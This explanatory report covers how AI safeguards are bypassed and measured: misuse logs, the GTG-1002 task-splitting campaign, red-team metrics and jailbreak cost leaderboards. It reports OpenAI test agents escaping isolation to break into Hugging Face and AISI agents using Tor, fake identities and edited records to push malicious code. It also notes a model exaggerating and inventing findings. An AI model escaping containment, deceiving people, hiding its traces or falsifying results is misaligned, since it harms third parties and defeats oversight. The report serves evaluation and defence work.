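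In another set of logs, a model refused to attack a live website without written authorization and declined to build a form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, the same user got help with password attacks by claiming to own the server. In one attack, the model's program tried about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked. A bypass does not always lead to a successful attack, so counting bypasses would overstate the harm.

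Talos often could not tell whether a user had permission to test a system. One log apparently belonged to a legitimate researcher, who had listed the systems that a bug bounty programme allowed people to test and recorded more than 40 findings with the model's help. Other users also claimed to have permission, and Talos remained unsure about some of them even after reading their logs.

The logs also leave some doubt about how much the AI contributed, since an attacker can have an AI tool without the attack depending on it. Talos found AI throughout the servers of one criminal who had secretly installed cryptocurrency mining software on other people's computers, up to 582 of which were connected at once. But the recovered conversations did not directly link AI to the mining software.

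### Espionage in small pieces

Hephaestus, one of the toolkits that Talos describes, divided each intrusion among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which was given the whole objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted. The operators broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia.

A Chinese state-sponsored group exploited the same aggregation gap in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The group's software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and assigned them to separate instances of Claude, which had no access to the wider plan. The operators also claimed to work for real cybersecurity companies and to be testing defences, so asking them about the purpose of a task would have produced an innocent answer.

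Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

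Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. At its peak, the group's software sent thousands of requests, several per second. This pace showed that a program was running the operation but did not prove bad intent, since legitimate agents also work quickly.

Anthropic does not give a start date for the campaign, so the delay before detection is unknown, but it was long enough for some intrusions to succeed. The investigation then took ten days, during which Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified victims and the authorities. Any account it had not yet identified could have remained active.

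After the attack, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers, began developing an early detection system for autonomous attacks, and worked on ways to investigate large, distributed operations. These changes address aggregation more directly than they address the false pretext. In spring 2026, LayerX found that claiming to be testing a network's defences still worked on Claude.

### Who gets caught?

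Providers regularly publish reports on the misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. According to CyberScoop, the cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who developed ways to exploit software flaws.

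Anthropic disrupted the operations it describes, but this is weak evidence of how well its monitoring works in general. A provider can't report operations it never noticed, and it chooses which of the detected ones to publish. The Associated Press, in a report on the website of the radio station WDBO, quotes Anthropic as saying that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. OpenAI and Google also publish threat reports, and any report based on accounts that a provider has caught has the same limitation.

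Even a large sample of banned accounts may not represent all attackers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of these accounts were used to write malware with AI. The share among all attackers may be lower, because requests for malware may be easier to recognise than requests for other kinds of help.

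Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model for cyberattacks. Of these, 300 ask for malware and 700 ask for help that looks more ordinary, such as research on a target. If the provider catches and bans 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, it bans 180 people who asked for malware and 70 who did not. The first group then makes up 72% of the banned accounts but only 30% of the attackers.

The bias can also affect later defences. Anthropic used its analysis of the banned accounts to update its classifiers and other detection tools. This should help it catch similar attackers, but the data contain no examples of behaviour that its monitoring missed completely. To find such behaviour, a provider needs outside evidence, for example from victims, other companies or seized computers.

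Talos's logs did not depend on a provider noticing the attacker, so they may include people whom no provider caught. But attackers who protect or delete their logs are less likely to appear in them, and someone skilled enough to develop a universal jailbreak may also be careful enough to hide it. The absence of elaborate jailbreaks from these logs is therefore only weak evidence that such jailbreaks are rare.

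The logs are much stronger evidence that attackers often don't need such methods. A few clear examples are enough to show that a plain claim of permission can work, even if the sample is incomplete. The well-resourced group GTG-1002 also relied on a false pretext, so simple methods are not limited to amateurs. This evidence mostly concerns cyberattacks and fraud, and it does not show that an unsupported claim would work for biological weapons, where providers block far more.

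The sources also disagree about how much an attacker's skill matters. According to CyberScoop's summary of Anthropic's September report, AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. Talos found that skill still largely determined what people achieved. Beginners built tools that worked poorly and that they struggled to repair, while experts built highly effective ones. The two sets of cases may differ because a provider that selects its most notable cases will include more beginners who achieved something remarkable and fewer who failed.

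Neither source can give an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts escaped notice. Comparing two sources could give a rough estimate of the share of attackers a provider catches. Suppose investigators recover logs from 50 accounts used in attacks, and the provider had already banned 20 of them. If those accounts were typical, the provider would be catching about 40% of attackers. The real share would probably be lower, because people who leave their logs exposed are likely to be careless in other ways that make them easier to catch.

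### The attack on Hugging Face

A developer can keep a full record of what its own agents do when they act without authorization. OpenAI used such records in its August 2026 technical report to reconstruct how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

Between 11 and 13 July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, did most of the damage. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, and it relied mainly on isolation to contain them. The models got around the network restrictions through a shared internal service, then broke in using credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

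The agents were looking for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the intrusion was serious. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. According to security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared related to the test. He asks why the US authorities are not prosecuting OpenAI under the country's computer crime law.

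Press reports in July dated OpenAI's first signs of trouble to the weekend after the attack. OpenAI's own report describes several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know how significant the messages were |
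| 27 June | A security tool reported that something was scanning the internal network | Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that it did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity by internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

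OpenAI's monitoring raised the June alert two weeks before the break-in, which gave the company time to act. The staff who investigated identified the right test, but they may have found the alert less alarming because a hacking test is expected to produce activity that looks like hacking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

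Fixing the route the agents had used was not enough either. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July, but by 8 July agents were back on the internet through another weakness. Stopping the tests until the company understood the agents' behaviour would have protected it better than repairing individual flaws.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered its link to the intrusion on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Each company had part of the evidence, and comparing it took one day after OpenAI found the credentials.

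OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that Auto-Review, its system for checking an agent's proposed actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI tested its own tools on an attack it already understood, and the results do not show how many false alarms the tools would have raised during other work. A day's notice would also have been shorter than the two weeks' notice from the June alert.

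The more important change may therefore be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June, staff let the test continue even after confirming that something unusual was happening. OpenAI is also working on a system that stops a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. Both changes will interrupt some legitimate research.

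By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all work with the research model and the models derived from it. It has also strengthened the network barriers around its sandboxes.

### The UK institute's incident

Less than two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident. AISI had given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape to get online. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute wanted to measure what the models could do under conditions similar to those of a capable human attacker.

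AISI gave agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

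AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began checking the agent's work within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. However, the behaviour had begun up to three days before the alert, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosted the software project. An agent that used only ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

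The programmer Simon Willison finds the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. AISI accepts that its choices contributed. It says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but did not review that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had not expected behaviour this severe. It doesn't know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or whether they believed everything was part of the exercise.

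Difficult tasks may have contributed to both incidents. The 898 tasks in OpenAI's test included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so removing impossible tasks would probably not prevent all rule-breaking.

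Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These figures can't support a comparison between the models because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The models also ran without their usual classifiers, so the percentages do not estimate how often the public versions would behave this way.

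AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. It is also checking that every task has a permitted solution.

AISI's count is more complete than a list of banned accounts, because the institute reviewed all 122 runs after the alert. But the institute examined this test closely only because one agent had used Tor. It is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, including any that never triggered an alert.

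## How is exploitability measured?

Exploitability is how much effort, money or skill an attacker needs to get a harmful result past all the safety layers. Evaluators can learn little about it from known incidents, because most failed attempts go unnoticed. They therefore use a red team, meaning people or systems that attack a defence with permission, and measure what the team needs to succeed.

### Designing the test

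An evaluator first decides which harm the safeguards should prevent. "Misuse in biology" is too vague to test, so experts narrow it to a particular route to harm and write requests that someone following that route would need answered. The requests must be harmful themselves, because the safeguards would let harmless substitutes through.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) work with FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Their *AI Security Leaderboard* used 360 requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Half of the requests state a harmful aim openly. The other half ask for technical details with few legitimate uses, and two outside specialists rated each of these.

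The choice of test questions affects the result. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found it harder to obtain harmful answers to unambiguously harmful questions than to the questions in older test sets. A provider that switched to such questions could appear to have better safeguards without having changed them.

The evaluator then decides what kind of attacker to imitate. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer concerned about novices who have less than $30,000 and little or no experience in the field. The developer's red-teamers should be more competent than these novices on average, so that the test is more likely to underestimate the safeguards than to overestimate them. The evaluator also decides what the attacker can see. A customer of a hosted model usually sees only its answers, while someone with a copy of an open-weight model can examine all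 its internal calculations.

During the test, the evaluator records how much effort the red team spends. Clymer and colleagues plot a curve for each red-teamer, showing the total number of requests answered after each hour of work. A red-teamer who gets one answer in the first hour and nothing more for a week has probably found a narrow jailbreak, while one who gets nothing for 40 hours and then gets every request answered has probably found a universal one.

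The evaluator also needs a rule for what counts as success. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. This comparison separates the effect of the safeguards from the limits of the model's knowledge. Suppose the unprotected model can usefully answer 60 of 100 harmful requests, and the red team gets 6 useful answers from the protected one. The safeguards blocked 54 of the 60 useful answers, or 90%. Without the comparison, the evaluator might credit them with stopping 94 of the 100 requests, including 40 that the model could not have usefully answered anyway.

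Finally, the evaluator needs a stopping rule. A team that finds no jailbreak in 40 hours has shown that it would need more than 40 hours to find one, not that the system is secure. Setting the rule in advance helps because otherwise a developer could repair each weakness, test again until the red team runs out of ideas, and report only the last round.

If a test stops at the first success, the result depends heavily on luck. Suppose a red team has the same chance of finding a universal jailbreak in every hour and needs ten hours on average. It will succeed within the first hour in about one test in ten, and it will need more than 23 hours in another one in ten. Several independent teams would give a much better estimate than one.

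### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that obtain the forbidden result | How good the attempts were and how many an attacker can make |
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | Skilled work needed | What the experts already knew |
| Money spent | Price of the queries needed | Labour, tools and banned accounts |
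| Bounty hours without a find | How long paid searchers have failed | How hard they tried, and finds they kept secret |
| False positives | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
| Time to detect and fix | How long a known weakness stays usable | Weaknesses that nobody has reported |

An attack success rate means little unless the evaluator explains what counts as an attempt. If an attacker sends 20 messages in one conversation and gets one forbidden answer, the success rate is 5% per message but 100% per conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several messages. Single-message attacks succeeded at similar rates against two of the 15 models, 2.19% and 2.74%. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%, more than a twofold difference. Against three other models, the longer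 attacks succeeded less often than single messages, so there is no simple way to convert one rate into the other.

Expert hours are easier to relate to a real attacker's effort, but Davies, who leads such tests at the UK AI Security Institute, calls them a "pretty rough metric". The institute's ten-minute jailbreak used an attack its experts already knew, so the time did not include the work of discovering it. Davies also says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. Ten hours in a later test may therefore represent stronger protection than ten hours in an earlier one.

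Timm and colleagues measure exploitability in money. They combine known jailbreak techniques into many different attacks and call an attack universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field. The estimated cost of finding one is roughly

cost = price per query × attacks tried × queries per attack

Suppose a query costs $0.05 and one attack in 200 is universal. Timm and colleagues test an attack on 103 requests to confirm that it is reliable. Testing every attack this way would cost about $1,030 before the first success. An attacker could instead try each attack on eight requests and run the remaining 95 only if it looks promising. If one attack in ten passes this first check, the average falls to 17.5 queries per attack and the total to $175. When Timm and colleagues assumed this kind of screening in their study, their estimate for one model's chemical safeguards fell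 from about $3,300 to $307. They also raise the estimate when the working attacks are all variations of one idea, because an attacker would have to come up with that idea.

These sums cover only queries to the model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that they are not market prices and assume an attacker who already has the testers' tools. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

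A search that finds no working attacks can still put an upper limit on how common they are likely to be. If none of 1,000 attacks chosen at random from a pool works, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks in the pool would work. Someone choosing attacks at random from the pool would then need more than about 333 tries on average. Timm and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate that, where they found no universal jailbreak, finding one would cost at least about $14,200 on average. A lucky attacker could pay less, and the estimate applies only to the pool they sampled, which excludes attacks that adjust to the model's responses.

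The same calculation works for a bounty programme. If participants search for 1,000 hours without finding a jailbreak, the average time needed to find one is probably more than about 333 hours, assuming every hour is equally likely to succeed. In practice, participants may repeat each other's ideas, and someone who finds a jailbreak may not report it if the reward is too small.

A false-positive rate depends on which harmless requests the evaluator uses. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several of their safeguards to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions, but the same settings blocked a different share of the requests in other harmless sets. A provider that wants to know how its safeguards affect virologists or security professionals has to test them on requests from those people's work.

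The time a provider needs to detect and fix jailbreaks determines how much of the time its system is exposed. Suppose attackers discover a new universal jailbreak every 30 days. If the provider takes three days to detect and fix each one, the system is exposed 10% of the time. If it takes 15 days, the system is exposed half the time. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that allows itself a month to respond to signs of rising risk. The developer therefore has to show that the risk would stay acceptable for that month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

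### Repeated attempts

A low success rate gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts follows the same formula as for the attacker with ten accounts:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In November 2026 Gray Swan reported a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse in one attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 13% after 10 attempts, about 51% after 50 and 94% after 200. These figures don't account for detection, which could end the attempts early.

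Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be far off in either direction. Suppose a test contains 1,000 attacks, of which 14 always work and the rest never do. The average success rate is 1.4%. Someone who picks one attack at random and repeats it 50 times still has a 1.4% chance of succeeding. Someone who tries 50 different attacks has a chance of about 51%. Someone who has learned which 14 work needs only one attempt.

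Gray Swan's public competitions suggest that successes cluster. In one set of results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. But only 1,179 participants, or 26%, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others probably made few attempts, but the most likely explanation is still that some people found methods that worked repeatedly, especially on the weaker models.

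An attacker who learns nothing can still succeed by repeating a request, because a model may answer it differently each time. Timm and colleagues sent each harmful request to the models ten times without any jailbreak. One model answered 7 of the 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear weapons at least once, while the other three answered none of them. Evaluators who send each request only once can miss this weakness.

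### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Many evaluators use a fixed set of known attacks because this takes few resources and lets them compare models under the same conditions. But providers often patch attacks that circulate publicly, and developers may train a defence on the same attacks later used to test it. The defence can then score well without stopping new attacks. Timm and colleagues therefore rewrote published attacks instead of copying them.

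Adaptive attackers also tailor their approach to the defence. Among other safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a probe of the model's internal activity, which separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the probe blocked none of the prompts from their main attack, which searched for wording that the probe would score as harmless.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference it makes when attackers adapt to a defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some defences added instructions to the prompt or trained the model on known attacks. Others filtered text or ran a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about.

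For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it to that defence. The automated attacks generated many prompts, scored the results and used the best prompts to improve the next round. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand.

The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against one specially trained model, but an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

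Some of the attacks worked even when the attacker didn't know the defence's design. An automated search got past one of the hidden checks 76% of the time without being told how the check worked, compared with 95% when given full details.

Human participants collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the participants, because a scenario counted as a success if any one participant solved it. But it shows that a defence can withstand an automated attack and still have a weakness that people can find.

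These results do not mean that an ordinary attacker would succeed 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much it would cost. Their search for ways past the filters used each filter's confidence score, which a provider can hide from customers. They also attacked the defences mainly one at a time and used different tests for different defences, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences or predict the success rate against a complete commercial system. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

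The study is strong evidence against relying on fixed tests, because determined attackers repeatedly broke defences that had near-zero attack success rates on those tests. Adaptive tests are also limited. If the attacks fail, the defence has withstood only those attackers with that budget, and others may still break it.

### Mistakes in judging and scope

Evaluators often have many thousands of answers to judge, so they use AI models. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer passed three automated checks: whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. The automated verdicts matched human labels on 89.0% of 600 answers. The automated judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

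Human labels can also be wrong. Reviewers rechecked the 84 answers on which the judge and the first human label disagreed. They saw neither verdict, and they overturned 18 of the human labels.

A judge that misses successes can make a jailbreak appear less than universal. If the misses are spread evenly, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%. This error may have contributed to Timm and colleagues finding no universal biology jailbreak for any of their four main models. It can't fully explain the result, because they found ten on an earlier model using the same threshold, and the four providers blocked most biology requests outright. Timm and colleagues acknowledge the missed successes but don't think these change the comparison between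 models.

An automated judge can also err by counting a harmless output as a successful attack. Because the judge is itself an AI model, an attack that the evaluator optimises for a high score may fool the judge without producing anything harmful. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successes by hand.

Even when an evaluator correctly judges that a model complied, the answer may not be useful, because a model can agree to help and then give vague or false instructions. Timm and colleagues required answers to be specific and relevant but did not check whether they were accurate. They cite research suggesting that the loss of accuracy caused by jailbreaks disappears as models become more capable. But Cunningham and colleagues still found a large loss in the attacks they measured on Claude Opus 4, so evaluators cannot assume that the loss is zero or that it will protect a newer model.

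Testing a single safety layer can make a system look weaker than it is, because another layer might have stopped the attack. Layers often miss the same attacks, so combining their separate test results can overstate how well the system is protected.

Many tests also end as soon as the model answers, before anyone could investigate or ban the account. These tests underestimate the security of a system whose reviewers respond quickly, because a real attacker would lose accounts and time. But tests that assume bans the reviewers would not make overestimate it. Testers can plant attacks in the reviewers' usual workload to estimate how often they would ban an attacker.

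Every test ends when the evaluator's time or money runs out. Timm and colleagues could choose from more than 100 million combinations of techniques, but they tried 1,500 and ran the full test only on those that passed two smaller tests. Two providers that both report "no universal jailbreak found" may have put very different amounts of time and money into the search. Their reports are informative only if they also give the hours spent, the number of attempts, and the attackers' skill and access.

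### From a result to a decision

A measurement does not show whether a system is safe enough to release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for making and justifying that decision:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the planned safeguards, including those that block harmful use, those that keep attackers from getting access, and those that maintain the protection over time.
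3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, for example from red-teaming and fixed tests, and have third parties collect or review some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that worked at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

The institute also suggests sharing this explanation with outside reviewers and publishing a version without sensitive details. These steps make it harder for a developer to choose its standard after seeing the results, but they do not set a minimum number of hours or dollars of protection.

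The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents Clymer and colleagues' work as one way to set such a threshold. Their "uplift model" estimates how much harm people would cause without the AI system, how much more they would cause with an unprotected version, and how much the safeguards reduce that increase.

Suppose a harmful project takes a novice 50 weeks without the AI model and 10 weeks with an unprotected one. Red-teaming indicates that getting past the safeguards would add 25 weeks, for a total of 35. If 2 people are willing to spend 50 weeks, 4 to spend 35 and 40 to spend 10, the unprotected model adds 38 attempts and the protected one adds 2. The full method also estimates each attempt's chance of success, which depends on how long the person works on it.

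The uncertain part of the calculation is how long people are willing to work, because there are few real cases to check the experts' estimates against. If 10 people, not 4, were willing to spend 35 weeks, the protected model would add 8 attempts, four times as many as before, even though the red-team result would be the same. A developer can therefore repeat the calculation with several plausible estimates and release the model only if the risk is acceptable under all of them.

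The calculation also goes out of date because, after release, many more people attack the safeguards than the developer could hire for a test. The developer Clymer and colleagues describe therefore keeps its red team working and updates the estimate whenever somebody finds a faster way past the safeguards. If the risk approaches the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the model.

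## How hard are current systems to exploit?

Some current systems are much harder to exploit than others. In mid-2026, two leading models resisted all 1,500 attacks in one test, while attacks that cost less than $300 to find worked on two others. Even the well-defended models are not secure against experts, who have found serious gaps in every leading model the UK AI Security Institute has tested.

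### Break rates in late 2026

By December 2026 Gray Swan had tested the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models. It attacks each model with jailbreaks, some in a single message and some over a longer conversation, and reports the chance that the model gives forbidden help in one attempt. It keeps the test questions private to keep them out of training data. The newest results, from mid-November, cover models from two developers.

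| Model | Developer | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gemini 4 Neon gave forbidden help about four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical requests and about twice as often on biological ones.

The spread was wider in a public competition that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November, in which people attacked 24 models without being told which was which. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Nvidia. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 333 attempts on average against Terra and about 9 against Nemotron, though a skilled attacker would need fewer.

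Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In prompt injection tests, Gray Swan compromised the open-weight Nemotron within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon, the best result of any model. Google's newest models did very well against these planted instructions, but Gemini 4 Neon did worse than OpenAI's models against users seeking help with weapons. A company choosing a model for an agent that reads strangers' emails could reasonably rank the developers differently from a government worried about chemical weapons.

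### A covert test of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested the four most widely used chatbots as of April 2026 (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) in the form available to ordinary customers. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) describes the results, which the GAO published on 18 November. Investigators asked two of the chatbots to plan a bombing and the other two to plan an attack on the electricity grid. All four refused at first. After the investigators applied known jailbreak techniques, each chatbot produced, in under 12 hours, a plan that the GAO considered viable.

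The GAO did not say which company's chatbot produced which plan, so we can't tell whether one was much harder to break than another. Twelve hours is only an upper limit, and the test covered versions available in spring, including the fast Gemini 3 Flash. But the test shows that people outside the AI companies and specialist laboratories could get past the safeguards of four popular products within a day.

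### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI's leaderboard compares the cost of breaking different models. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,500 attacks on four leading models. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

They tested each attack separately in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack first had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a field, then on at least half of another 24. Attacks that passed both checks were tested on the full set of 72 requests and counted as universal if they worked on at least 75%. Screening attacks this way saved a great deal of money and probably missed few universal ones. If the judge makes no mistakes, an attack that works on 75% of requests has only about a 3% chance of failing the first check.

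| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol cost at least 51 times as much as breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least 245 times as much as breaking Grok 4.5. These costs cover only queries to the model.

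Skill made a large difference against the weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert did not tailor the attacks to any particular model, and someone who did might have found more. However, the random attacks tended to do best in the same fields as the expert's, so a developer could use a cheap automated search to find where its safeguards are weakest.

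FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one result by claiming that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested. The technical report requires success in only one field, and none of the attacks was universal in biology on any of the four models. Most jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one field.

### What it means that two models "held"

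Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", meaning that none of the 1,500 attacks worked on at least 75% of the requests in any field. An attack that worked on 70% of them would have missed this threshold but still been very useful to an attacker. Two slightly older models from the same developers, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also held, so the result is probably not specific to one release.

Timm and colleagues fixed the attacks in advance, though some included a scripted follow-up message. They left out adaptive attacks because these would have been too expensive to run at this scale, and they acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. They also tested only conversations, so the results do not cover agents.

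Current systems look easier to exploit when success is defined less strictly. Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns by steering the conversations gradually, and obtained potentially dangerous answers, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. This is consistent with FAR.AI's result, because getting a few dangerous answers is much easier than finding a method that reliably bypasses safeguards across a whole field.

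Timm and colleagues did not test the four models under identical conditions. They set Grok and Gemini to reason at length throughout, but used a medium reasoning setting for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the first round. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium setting should have helped the attacks on Claude and GPT, the two models that resisted them.

Results like these also go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its refusal test change from one day to the next, which suggests that providers adjust safeguards without releasing a new model. Google and xAI, the developer of Grok, have released newer models since July. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, an undated ranking from a security vendor, places the later Grok 4.7 third for security. F5 uses a different test,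 so the ranking does not show that xAI has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found, but the July result may no longer apply.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards together with the leaderboard. To meet the standard, a model must have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of a defined set of common jailbreaks can reliably make it give actionable help with cyberattacks or weapons capable of mass casualties.

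Timm and colleagues ask only whether a developer has adopted defences that its competitors already use, not how secure a model has to be, which would require a detailed study of the attackers and the harm they could do. Several companies have publicly described such defences and run them in their products, so a developer can't easily argue that the standard is technically infeasible. Timm and colleagues recommend filters that check requests and answers in the context of the whole conversation, and monitors that check the model's reasoning or internal activity. They also advise developers to test combinations of jailbreaks, because a model may resist two techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them.

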